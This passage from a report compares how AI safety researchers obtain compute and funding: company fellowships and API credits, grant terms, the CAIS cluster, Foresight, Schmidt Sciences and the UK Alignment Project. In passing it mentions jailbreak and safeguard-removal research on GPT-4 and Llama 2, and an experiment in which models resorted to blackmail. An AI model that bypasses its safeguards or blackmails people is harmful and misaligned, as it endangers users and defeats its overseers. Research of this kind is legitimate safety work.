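Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025, that over 65 percent have published work from it, and that over 35 percent of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work on safety. Its January posting reported that over 80 percent had produced papers and over 40 percent had received full-time offers. These higher figures may be compatible with the others, since recent fellows may not have finished their papers and some people turn offers down. Some fellows work outside safety in the narrow sense. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026)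 lists five tracks, including reinforcement learning and "ML Systems & Performance", and work on either could easily make models more capable.

OpenAI closed applications on 3 May and promised answers by 25 July for a start on 14 September, so someone who applied on the last day waited 134 days to begin. OpenAI calls the programme a pilot, and its call for applications announced no second round for researchers who missed the deadline. Anthropic accepts applications on a rolling basis and set 18 October as the cut-off for its January cohort, a wait of about three months.

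The Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships also share an intermediary, Constellation, a non-profit in Berkeley that supports AI safety research. Constellation manages applications and interviews for Anthropic. It also provides desks for OpenAI's fellows, and OpenAI directs their enquiries to a Constellation address. Constellation runs its own fellowship, Astra, which provides a stipend of $8,400 a month and about $15,000 a month for compute. An applicant who makes a poor impression at Constellation may therefore have a weaker chance at all three fellowships, though there is no public evidence that Constellation shares its judgments between them.

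### A thousand dollars of credits

At the earlier illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, $1,000 in credits buys 100 million tokens, a twentieth of what the example evaluation of long tasks needed. The same credits cover more work when the questions are short. A study that asks a model 20,000 questions, at 2,000 tokens per question and answer, would use 40 million tokens and leave enough to repeat the whole study if something went wrong.

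Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month, so decisions take at most about five weeks. It gets thousands of applications a month and replies only to the successful ones. It reserves the right to reject an application for any reason and doesn't explain its rejections. The process was different in May 2024, when Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes* asked researchers to email a few sentences about their plans and promised a reply within a few business days.

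OpenAI is slower because it reviews applications only in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants can expect their credits four to six weeks after the review ends. A researcher who just misses the March review would start work in July or later. But OpenAI does email every applicant after its review, and it says it especially wants to support people with limited financial and institutional resources. Credits belong to the account and institution named in the application, so a doctoral student who moves to another university has to apply again.

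Neither programme gives researchers access to a model's internals. OpenAI lists interpretability among its areas of interest and asks how its models work "mechanistically", but its credits return only text, which is little help in answering that. Anthropic rules out fine-tuning and unreleased models, which it reserves for a very small number of pre-deployment testing partners.

The rules are most awkward for researchers who attack safeguards. Such a researcher might write thousands of prompts meant to make a model explain something dangerous, which makes the account look like a criminal's to the company's filters. Anthropic doesn't exempt recipients from its usage policy and acts when an account's rate of violations crosses a threshold. It suggests that researchers who already collaborate closely with an Anthropic employee ask that person to start an internal approval process, and that anyone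 working on jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) apply to a bug bounty programme.

A similar researcher cannot be sure what OpenAI's rules allow. Its credit programme invites work on misuse and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but in October 2025 its *Usage policies* prohibited "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Testing under an approved proposal is arguably solicited, though the programme's terms state only that researchers remain bound by the policies. The *Usage Policies* now allow OpenAI to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Researchers can appeal against a suspension, which most funders do not offer, but a short project may not have time for an appeal.

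Both companies have been more generous to science in general than to safety research. According to UBC's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025), Anthropic offered scientists up to $20,000 in API credits, 20 times its standard award for safety work. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that OpenAI would give selected academics its most advanced models free through 2027 and let each invite four collaborators. Science programmes may have bigger budgets because they advertise what the models can do. Some safety researchers could presumably qualify too, but a ChatGPT account is poorly suited to experiments that must send the same prompt 10,000 times.

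### Bigger grants with a publication clause

Thinking Machines' credits pay for Tinker, its service for training and running open-weight models on the company's machines. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* explains that this kind of service matters for safety work because researchers can control the training without having to manage the hardware or hold the weights. The author expected it to make reinforcement learning experiments on big models substantially easier. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, disclosed that Thinking Machines had given it early access.

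Thinking Machines Lab's grants cover the training experiments that Anthropic's credits exclude. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests, for example, fine-tuning a model to be better at defending computers and measuring how much better it also becomes at attacking them. It also suggests testing whether an open-weight model's safeguards survive retraining meant to remove them. A $50,000 grant spread over six months is about $8,300 a month, a little over half of a fellow's compute budget, and doesn't include a salary.

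Thinking Machines Lab's award is 50 times the size of OpenAI's, and it also comes quickly. The call opened on 24 August 2026 and closed on 25 September, and *Safety Research Grants* promised a review within a week of the deadline. The company provides the credits within 30 days of receiving an acceptance and the necessary paperwork, so a successful applicant could be running experiments about five weeks after the deadline.

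The contract is stricter. Recipients own their work and must put anything they publish under an open licence. But before publishing work that "uses, incorporates or is based on any Company Materials or references us", they must send the company a copy and wait for written approval. "Company Materials" includes components of the company's services. Read narrowly, this covers a paper that reproduces the company's code or documents. A broad reading would also cover almost any result produced with Tinker, and would require approval for a paper merely because it thanks Thinking Machines for the credits. The terms set no deadline for the company's answer and list no grounds for refusal.

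This matters most for the research that Thinking Machines calls for. In its announcement, the company asks how far safeguards degrade as an attacker spends more time and data, and mentions that it has just released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. A researcher could take the money, show that Inkling's safeguards can be removed in an afternoon, and then need the company's permission to publish the result. The company may not intend to block such a paper, and may only want to keep secrets out of print and stop people from implying an endorsement. A clause written for those purposes could limit the review to 30 days and to confidential material, as research contracts often do. An institution can negotiate this by signing a separate agreement with the company, which overrides the standard terms.

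Several other clauses shift risk to the researcher. The company gets a permanent licence to use the results, including to train its own models. Recipients must cover the company's costs if their work or a breach of the terms leads to a claim against it, while the company's own liability is capped at $100. The company can change the terms at any time, and continued participation counts as consent. A university's lawyers might scrutinise these terms more than an independent researcher, who would probably sign without much thought.

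### After the award

A university researcher with credits may still lack the university's permission to use them. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) calls this the authorization gap, meaning the gap between being awarded access and being authorised to use it in research. Lavinda, a chemist who had won access for her own group, surveyed programme documents and recorded what happened to one request.

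The survey covered 15 publicly documented routes by which academic or non-profit researchers could get access to frontier models or compute, as they stood on 19 September 2026. Ten met its criteria. It excluded two general cloud-credit programmes, from Google and Amazon, because their pages didn't mention AI, and three others because their deadlines had passed. AI companies ran six of the remaining ten, including both of the $1,000 credit programmes, a public agency ran one, and universities or a consortium ran three. The sample contains no fellowships, and most of the programmes support science in general.

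Lavinda wrote a codebook of ten questions, tried it on three programmes, revised it once and then froze it. The coders applied it to the saved pages in two model-assisted passes, each without access to the other's answers. When a page did not address a question, they recorded that as a finding.

Nine of the ten programmes stated who could apply. They were much vaguer about what followed.

| Finding | First pass | Second pass | Agreement (κ) |
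|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of access not stated | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1.000 |
| No measure of use or outcomes | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.492 |
| Liability not stated | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.355 |
| No direct path from award to use established | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.275 |

Cohen's kappa, κ, corrects for agreement expected by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance, then κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ). On the path from award to use, the passes matched for five of ten programmes. Given how often each pass used each category, chance would have produced 3.1 matches, so κ = (0.50 − 0.31) ÷ (1 − 0.31) = 0.275, which is low.

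The figure of 8 or 9 programmes combines confirmed, possible and unclear mismatches between the award and its intended use. The first pass found one confirmed mismatch, one possible and six unclear. The second found none confirmed, five possible and four unclear. As Lavinda acknowledges, the survey gives good evidence that programme pages are vague, but very little evidence about how many researchers are held up.

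Even perfect agreement between the passes doesn't guarantee that the coding is correct. Both recorded the duration of OpenAI's free access for academics as unstated, yet Axios had reported in July that it would run through 2027. The page Lavinda saved may have left out the date, in which case the coding is correct, but applicants would have had to find the date in the news. The two passes, made by similar AI systems, could also have missed the same sentence.

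Lavinda originally expected the programmes to contain many hidden demands on institutions, such as an approval that an applicant couldn't obtain alone and that the eligibility rules didn't mention. Both passes found only three across all ten programmes, and she reports that the evidence did not support her hypothesis. She focused on the authorization gap only after that, so this finding should be tested on new programmes. The two passes also produced different counts of stated eligibility conditions in the same documents, 54 and 37, mostly because of differences in whether a form with several parts was counted as one condition or several.

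The second part of the study follows a 25-seat workspace that Lavinda administered at one US university. Under the university's policy, staff were to contact the information technology department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted scientific information, and what approval that would need. The system created a ticket, but eighteen days later she had received no decision or request for documents and had not been told who was responsible. The university still had not replied when she published.

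This is one case, chosen because it had gone wrong and reported by the person it had gone wrong for. Her account is the only evidence for the date of the request, which the screenshots don't show. The study doesn't establish that the university refused or that anybody behaved badly, and plenty of ordinary requests take longer than 18 days. It does show that a provider can count a workspace as awarded and a university can count a request as received while no research happens.

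For safety researchers, the gap is probably widest in the programmes that run through institutions. OpenAI's credits require an affiliation, and they expire after a year whether or not the institution has approved their use. Thinking Machines refuses to pay overhead, the percentage that universities add to grants to cover buildings and administration, so a recipient may have to obtain a waiver, find the money elsewhere or withdraw. A fellow who works full-time from Constellation's offices has fewer forms to fill in but would be hurt more by a delay, since 18 days is 15 percent of a four-month fellowship and only 5 percent of a year.

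Lavinda proposes that programmes report how many awards lead to any use, how long recipients take to first use them, whether the institution has cleared the work, whether it continues after, say, 90 days, and who is responsible for added participants. Providers could get the first two figures from their own billing records. By her coding, neither $1,000 programme publishes any measure of use or outcomes.

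### Does company money steer the research?

A company can influence outside safety research without telling researchers what to write, because it chooses which topics and people to support. Anthropic gives credits for topics that it considers high priority, and its mentors propose the projects that fellows choose from. Researchers may also avoid projects that would embarrass the sponsor because they hope for a job or a second grant. Over a third of Anthropic's past fellows have joined the company, so the hope of a job is realistic. The field could end up knowing a great deal about misbehaving models, which companies want to fix, and much less about whether a company should have released a model at all.

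The best evidence that sponsors shape research comes from medicine. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri et al., 2018) reviewed 36 studies, mostly about health. Nineteen compared research topics by funding source and showed that industry favoured questions about products and activities it could sell. Seven used internal company documents to describe how industries had promoted lines of research that supported their legal and political positions. Sponsorship can also affect results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled studies of drugs and medical devices and found that manufacturer-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than the rest.

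Evidence from computer science is thinner. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that roughly half of the faculty with traceable funding at four leading universities had taken money from large technology companies. This does not show whether the money changed anyone's work. No comparable study of safety fellowships exists, and the fellowships are too new for one.

The medical findings apply only partly to AI research. A drug company that sponsors a trial wants a particular answer about its product, while a company that funds research into deceptive models often wants the truth, because it has to fix the problem or sell the model with it. Companies have a stronger incentive to steer research when the true answer would harm them, such as on how easily their own safeguards fail or how they compare with competitors.

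Defenders of these programmes can point to fellows' published work, such as the blackmail experiment, which Anthropic advertises even though it made models across the industry look bad. Under its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on its API, including work on weaknesses and bias, and doesn't require prior approval, though it reserves the right to take action over papers on security or misuse. These are real signs of independence. But Anthropic chose the examples on its own page, and nobody outside knows what happened to the projects of the fellows who haven't published, about a third of the total. Most of those projects are probably unfinished or uninteresting, as research usually is.

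A better defence is that much of the work uses open-weight models. A researcher who has downloaded the weights can repeat an experiment on rented chips after the grant ends, and so can a critic with no connection to the sponsor. That protects results better than it protects the choice of questions. It doesn't help with research on closed models or with Thinking Machines' approval clause, which applies to the publication regardless of who can download the model.

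In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reviewed seven developers and found no mentoring or funding for outside safety researchers at DeepSeek, Meta, xAI or Zhipu AI. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both provided many mentors for MATS, an independent training programme for safety researchers, and Anthropic also had its fellowship and research credits. OpenAI offered research credits, provided one MATS mentor and had funded a $10 million round of grants in 2023.

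The same indicator ranks the companies almost in reverse on access to models. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu had published the weights of their frontier models, while Google and xAI had published only those of weaker models. OpenAI sold a service for fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. For Anthropic, the institute listed one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had received employee-level access. In 2025, then, a researcher could get help or an open frontier model, but not both from the same company. The indicator predates OpenAI's fellowship and the Thinking Machines grants, which combine an open model with money.

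If company support disappeared, some of this work would stop, and losing the funding would hardly make the researchers more independent. But there are other sources of money. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable foundation, expected to spend about $40 million over five months in 2025 through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, on anything from quick grants for API credits to new research organisations. Companies can also give money and let others choose the projects, as OpenAI has done with a gift to a fund run by the British government.

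Another objection is that fellows' research may be independent and still make no difference. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*, points out that fellows usually have no authority over product releases and that OpenAI didn't explain how it would use their findings. Anthropic has at least one counterexample. One of its fellows developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of attacks, and the company says the method became a key part of its safeguards. But that finding also helped the company sell its product, so a better test would be how it responds to a fellow who concludes that a release should wait.

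Anthropic could settle part of the argument with data it already has. Thousands of people apply for its credits each month, and some must narrowly miss out. Anthropic could compare what they went on to study and publish with the work of applicants who narrowly succeeded. A large difference would suggest that the credits change the research, and a small one that the company mostly picks people who would have done the same work anyway. Thinking Machines could more simply publish how many papers it has reviewed, how long each review took, and how many it refused.

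## Clusters and grants paid for by philanthropy: the Center for AI Safety and the Foresight Institute

Charities, which have no models of their own to sell, also pay for safety researchers' compute. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, has given outside researchers free time on a cluster, a group of linked machines that many users share. Foresight Institute offers money, desks and access to small private clusters, and funds people who want to build their own. Large foundations mostly cover compute as part of ordinary research grants. None of this support is permanent. The Center's cluster once had 256 chips, but by November 2026 it had 80 and the Center was taking no new outside applications.

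### How the free cluster works

Staff at the Center for AI Safety approve each project separately, so a group with a new project has to apply again. The lead researcher can add up to four collaborators, or more with the staff's consent. Applicants can request one or two four-month periods of access. These periods end at review points in early February, June and October, just after the deadlines of the main machine-learning conferences. At each review point, the lead researcher has to send an update to keep the group's access. Staff decide on extensions based on the new proposal and what the group has already produced on the cluster.

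An approved group has no cap on chips or GPU-hours, but its jobs wait in a queue managed by a program called SLURM. The researcher submits a script stating how many chips the job needs, and SLURM starts the job when it reaches the front and enough chips are free. According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*, a job's rank depends on its size, how long it has waited, and how much the group has used the cluster compared with other groups. SLURM users call the last factor fair share. One standard formula for it is *F* = 2^(−*U*/*S*), where *S* is the share of the cluster a group is entitled to and *U* is the share it has recently used. A group entitled to 5 percent scores 1 if it has used nothing, 0.5 if it has used 5 percent, and 0.25 if 10 percent. The documentation doesn't give the Center's own formula or weights, but any version of fair share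 lowers the rank of heavy users' jobs.

Jobs that need many chips also rank lower, and no job can run for more than 48 hours unless staff agree. This makes the cluster much better for small experiments than for training from scratch. Its chips are Nvidia A100s, which came out in 2020 and have about a third of the H100's peak speed. The training run described at the start, which took about 5,300 hours on an H100, would take about 17,000 on an A100, or almost three days on all 256 chips and about nine days on 80. Storage is also limited to 500 gigabytes per user by default, while the earlier interpretability example produced 16 terabytes from one layer of one model. Staff usually decide on requests for more storage within two or three days.

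Staff can also move a job up the queue, case by case, when a researcher asks. In the weeks before conference deadlines, when demand for chips is highest, they may leave the ranking to SLURM alone, which is probably fairer to researchers who don't know the staff. People in training programmes and other early-career researchers usually get access only to certain machines.

### Work that makes models safer only by making them better

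The Center excludes research that improves general capabilities, such as accuracy or reasoning on typical tasks, and research that improves safety only by improving those capabilities. For example, a project that trains a model to reason better is out of scope even if the model gives less dangerous medical advice as a result. A project that makes a model harder to trick without making it smarter would qualify. Staff are particularly interested in this kind of work and in research into what happens inside models.

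The Center's own research helps explain the rule. *Safetywashing*, a paper summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), found that scores on most language-model benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, correlate closely with general capability and training compute. If bigger models do better on a safety test anyway, a higher score is weak evidence of useful safety work. The rule would keep out much of the mixed work that companies find hard to classify. It may also keep out valuable projects, since an AI assistant that helps people check another AI's work has to be good at reasoning.

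Anyone who uses the cluster for an unapproved topic faces temporary or permanent suspension, and the Center for AI Safety's rules don't describe an appeal process. Enforcement is probably loose. SLURM records how many chips a job used but not what the experiment was for, so staff presumably rely on progress reports and finished papers.

The Center's publication terms are more generous than those of Thinking Machines. Researchers don't need approval to publish a paper. The Center asks them to acknowledge the cluster and state that the opinions are their own, and it may feature their work on its website.

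### From 256 chips to 80

*Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, an old application form from the Center for AI Safety, describes 256 A100s and was primarily for professors because capacity was limited. It was closed to everyone when the Center last updated it. An older copy of the cluster's web page also lists 256 chips, but at that time the Center accepted new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. That restriction probably dates from 2025 or later, because Schmidt Sciences announced its first such grants in February 2025. In November 2026, the page listed 80 chips and the Center accepted no new outside applicants.

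The Center gives no reason for the cut, but it hosted the cluster on Oracle's cloud, so the number of chips depended on a continuing arrangement with a provider. At an illustrative two dollars per GPU-hour, 256 chips cost about 4.5 million dollars a year and 80 cost about 1.4 million. The Center may have lost funding, faced a higher price at renewal, or decided that ageing A100s were a poor use of its money, but no public information confirms any of these explanations. The remaining 80 chips have the combined peak speed of about 25 H100s, roughly what three or four company fellows could rent with their compute budgets.

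The figures for the cluster's output are also inconsistent. The web page lists about 100 papers and more than 150 researchers, but the Center for AI Safety had already reported 109 papers, around 350 researchers and over 4,000 citations in December 2024. A running total can't fall, so the web page is probably out of date or counts fewer kinds of user. Of the 109 papers, 77 came in 2024. At the illustrative price, that year's compute would have cost about 58,000 dollars per paper, though many papers surely used other machines too.

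Some of the supported work embarrassed large companies. Researchers on one project found a way to automatically bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Those on another spent a few hundred dollars retraining Meta's Llama 2 and cut the rate at which it refused harmful instructions to below 1 percent. A company might hesitate to sponsor either project against its own model, but the second needed so little money that the team could probably have rented the chips itself. The list also includes many papers that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, co-wrote, so not all of the output reflects help to outsiders.

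### Foresight's money, desks and chips

The Foresight Institute runs hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, and in 2026 it added a partner hub in Cape Town with the Cape Institute for Safe AI. In June 2026, its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* put the programme's total funding at around $3 million a year, in grants of $10,000 to $100,000. The annual total would pay for about 24 four-month Anthropic fellowships, including their compute. Applicants could ask for money, office space, compute or any combination. Those who wanted compute had to state how much they needed and why. Eligible projects received either a compute budget or time on local machines, and Foresight offered the local machines especially for work that required privacy.

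The programme has become slower since it began. In its launch post, *AI for safety and science nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area*, the Foresight Institute promised monthly deadlines after the first round and offered free compute even to people without a grant. By June the deadlines were quarterly and review took about two months. The autumn call had a single deadline, 31 October, and review took about three months. Applicants could let Foresight pass their proposal to another funder, Lightcone Commons, without filling in a second form.

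The autumn grants are typically larger, at $30,000 to $100,000, but have stricter conditions. Foresight used to prefer open-source projects and allow exceptions for good reasons, although it now requires grantees to publish their code, data and outputs. This suits most research, but it is awkward for someone who builds tools for breaking safeguards and would rather not release them publicly. Foresight also strongly favours people who will work at a hub, so a researcher in Nairobi or São Paulo has a weaker chance with an equally good proposal.

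Only part of this money goes to safety. The autumn call also covers nanotechnology and whole-brain emulation, and the call for local compute is mainly about giving ordinary people their own machines. The Foresight Institute suggests a prototype cluster that an average person could set up at home, software that runs it without expert help, and a business plan for selling such clusters widely. Safety researchers could use the same designs, though the call isn't aimed at them.

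### Buying a server or renting one

Besides the risks of higher prices and lost access, Foresight warns that a provider can see a customer's data and that a government might redirect rented chips. Whether owning is cheaper depends mostly on how much the machine is used, because an owner pays for it even when it is idle.

An eight-chip H100 server with an assumed price of 300,000 dollars, written off over three years, costs its owner 8,333 dollars a month. Electricity and cooling add 1,400 dollars and a tenth of an engineer's time adds 1,250, bringing the total to about 11,000 dollars a month. The server can supply 5,840 GPU-hours a month. If renting costs *r* dollars per GPU-hour, owning is cheaper when the fraction of available hours the group uses is greater than 11,000 ÷ (5,840 × *r*).

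| Rental price avoided | Dollars per GPU-hour | Use at which owning becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Completed rentals (EconoTimes) | 2.74 | 69% |
| Median advertised rate (EconoTimes) | 3.53 | 53% |
| Amazon, on demand (IntuitionLabs) | 6.88 | 27% |

A single research group would struggle to reach 69 percent, because it might run experiments day and night for three weeks before a deadline and then spend a month writing. But the threshold falls as rents rise, and H100 rents rose by about a third during 2026, so a group that bought a server in January would be glad it did. The bigger obstacle is the upfront cost, since Foresight's typical maximum grant would cover only a third of this server.

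Real clusters provide a rough check on the price argument. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* estimates that one university cluster delivered about 810,000 GPU-hours in the year to date and avoided 2.7 million dollars in cloud charges, or about 3.33 dollars per GPU-hour. The university warns that this estimate uses public list prices, which a large customer would negotiate down, and leaves out the cluster's staff, buildings, power and cooling. It also leaves out the cloud's charges for moving data, which would raise the estimate. The figure therefore shows that an owned cluster can do a lot of work, but not how much the university saved.

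Low use is a problem even at large institutions. Duke OIT's *The on-prem model of Mistral is no longer available* (2026) announced that Duke University was switching off a language model on its own hardware because hardly anyone used it. Duke returned the chip to a shared cluster, where other researchers could use it. An individual with a machine at home has no shared cluster to return it to. Foresight suggests selling idle time through OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to companies running AI models. In the example above, a group that used its server 40 percent of the time would need to sell every idle hour and earn about 1.31 dollars for each to match the cheapest rental price. That would be difficult because customers prefer suppliers whose machines are always available, and a research group may need its server back before a conference deadline.

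Selling idle time also weakens the security argument for owning hardware, because strangers' requests then run on the machine that holds the private data. The argument is reasonable without outside customers, since a researcher studying how a model could help an attacker may not want prompts and results on a company's servers. But the owner then has to protect them. ESIIL's *LLM hosting data centers*, from an environmental data-science centre in the United States, lists user access, security, backups, monitoring and upgrades among the jobs of a group that hosts its own models. It says that a lab can often maintain a small server, while a service for a whole university needs a professional platform. In a talk at Cambridge, Daniels (2026) described significant engineering difficulties in turning raw hardware into a reliable service, including closing off routes for attack. He planned to release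 his team's software and records of design decisions so that others could skip some of the work. A well-run cloud is probably more secure for a small safety group without an engineer.

Old chips keep working for years, though they slowly lose access to current software. Stanford University's *Cluster Upgrade (Summer 2026)* (2026) describes new driver software for Nvidia cards from the generation introduced in 2018 onward. The upgrade left out the two previous generations, but Stanford still had some of those cards in its cluster about nine years after their release. Memory is a tighter limit for safety research, because the best open-weight models keep growing and a server that held last year's model may not hold the next one. Renters can in principle move to newer chips, but the Center's cloud cluster still consisted of six-year-old A100s in 2026.

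Foresight's case for owning hardware is strongest on the risk of losing access. If the Center had owned its 256 chips, it would have kept them through a bad year for donations, though they would have aged and it would still have had to pay for electricity. A group that rents has to give machines back when it can't pay. Shared ownership, in which several groups use one cluster and pay an engineer to maintain it, would keep most of that protection and solve much of the problem of idle time. Foresight's call allows for this when it mentions connecting small machines to larger community clusters.

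### Compute inside a research grant

Most charitable money for compute probably comes through ordinary research grants rather than special programmes, with researchers listing compute in their budgets beside salaries and travel. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funded compute this way in the 2025 call described earlier. These grants tie compute to a research plan that someone has already judged, and the researcher can choose the provider.

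In its 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI, Schmidt Sciences let applicants request either money for compute or time on the foundation's own machines, subject to availability. Grants ran for one to three years, with a lower tier of up to $1 million and an upper tier of $1 million to $5 million or more. At $2.74 an hour per H100, $300,000 would keep about four chips running throughout a three-year grant. Researchers who take money risk rising rental prices during the grant, while those who use the foundation's machines avoid that risk but depend on its hardware and queue.

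Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, was one of the first recipients of Schmidt Sciences' safety grants. His project assesses whether AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks, according to the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*. Schmidt Sciences also arranged for compute from the Center for AI Safety and API access from OpenAI. The school doesn't report the size of the award, but Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) reports $10 million in funding for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each.

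A charitable grant can still leave a researcher dependent on a company. Kang could run open-weight models on the Center's chips, but he needed OpenAI's cooperation to use its models. Another recipient, Zico Kolter, sat on OpenAI's board. He is also a respected academic who co-wrote the GPT-4 jailbreak paper, so his grant is little evidence of favouritism, but it does show how few people the field draws on.

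### Answerable to donors

Foundations don't have to justify their choices to voters or customers. At the Center, the same staff approve projects, move jobs up the queue and suspend users. Public programmes that allocate machine time by peer review can also make poor choices, but applicants can usually see the procedure and complain to someone with authority over it. The Center's sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. An applicant who had opposed the bill might reasonably wonder whether that would count against them, though there is no sign that staff favour researchers who agree with them about legislation.

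Donors' beliefs also affect which projects look worthwhile. Foresight scores proposals on how much they reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and on whether they can make progress before the arrival of AGI, an AI system about as capable as people at most tasks, which Foresight expects soon. A researcher who thinks AGI is decades away, or who studies discrimination by present-day systems, is at a disadvantage. Foresight is open about these criteria, so researchers can take them into account before applying.

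Defenders of private funding reply that a researcher can try several donors, and that a small funder can back an odd or unpopular project without persuading a committee. The benefit of trying several donors depends on how independently they decide. If five funders each have a 20 percent chance of supporting a project and decide independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. If all five follow the same advisers, the chance stays at 20 percent.

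These funders are only partly independent of one another. When the Center accepted new outside users only if they held Schmidt Sciences grants, applicants whom the foundation refused could not use the cluster either. Schmidt Sciences also supported a benchmark competition that the Center ran, and Foresight has funded Hendrycks. These links can save funders from repeating a careful review, but they leave a researcher whom the first reviewer misjudged with fewer places to apply. Foresight has different backers, which makes it more independent. They include Protocol Labs, a company known for decentralised data storage, although its support may also make Foresight readier to believe in decentralised compute.

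The claim that small funders move faster is weaker. Foresight takes three months to review applications, which is no faster than Anthropic's fellowship, and Schmidt Sciences promised summer decisions on applications due in mid-May. Some small funders surely are faster, but neither of these programmes is an example.

Control of a fund can also change after donors have contributed. The AI Safety Fund pooled money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with gifts from Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and other philanthropists. An independent non-profit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the forum, which the same four companies founded, then took over the fund's management and reserved the remaining money for narrowly scoped projects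 on urgent problems.

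## A government fund with company partners: the UK's Alignment Project and national computers

Britain's Alignment Project also pools money from companies and foundations, but a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), runs it. UK AISI also tests companies' most powerful models before release. By February 2026 the fund had more than £27 million, and its first round was open to researchers anywhere in the world. The government also pays for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 AI chips, and gives researchers based in the UK time on it. A 2026 call offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, but AI safety was not among the call's priority areas.

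### Sixty projects from 800 applications

The institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. The first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business AWS, and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

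AWS also offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the government's press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* names Anthropic as another supplier of compute. Anthropic probably offered API credits, which the institute later listed alongside cloud computing. At Amazon's list price of $6.88 per GPU-hour, £5 million would rent about 970,000 H100-hours. Split evenly among 60 projects, that would give each about 16,000 hours, enough to run three or four chips for six months. But UK AISI's *How to apply* says the institute tailors each package to the project, so a mathematician might get no compute and a team that trains models might get a lot.

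UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was £450,000, or about $600,000. The average in Schmidt Sciences' first round of safety grants was about $370,000.

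The winners' need for compute varies widely. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are studying rules and incentives for deployed AI systems, including what happens when a designer deliberately makes a system forget things. They may need very little compute. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to steer a model towards safer behaviour. Their test requires training models at a meaningful scale. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning.

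### From the call to the award

The institute invited universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams worldwide to apply, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) confirms that there was no restriction on nationality. However, the lead applicant, even on an independent team, needed an employment contract with an eligible organisation for the length of the grant. Most doctoral students therefore couldn't lead a project, although they could work on one.

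The 60 projects come from eight countries, according to the government's second press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Without a count of applications by country, outsiders can't tell whether the other 34 countries sent weaker proposals, very few proposals, or good ones that were rejected.

Applicants began with a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. The institute's researchers judged it on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team and budget were adequate. Shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks developing their proposals into full applications with help from a Research Sponsor, one of the institute's experts. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. The institute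 kept sponsors off the panel so that they couldn't argue for applications they had helped write.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set a fast timetable. Applications closed on 10 September 2025 and the first results were due on 17 September, which would have given reviewers one week for more than 800 proposals. Final decisions were due between 5 and 19 November, at most 112 days after the launch. The institute announced the winners on 20 February 2026, 205 days after the launch and 163 days after the first deadline. Some winners may have heard earlier, and money from new partners may have changed the final list. Based on the public dates, however, the fund was slower than Foresight's three-month review.

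The institute recommended projects of only four to six months and normally paid monthly in arrears. The host of an average project lasting six months would therefore spend about £75,000 before the first payment arrived, which is easy for a university but hard for a new non-profit. Grants could cover rented compute but not equipment for long-term use, such as a researcher's own server. If the lead researcher moved to another university, the funding agreement ended. Applicants who weren't shortlisted got no individual feedback, and the guidance doesn't mention an appeals process.

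### Partners from several countries, without a treaty

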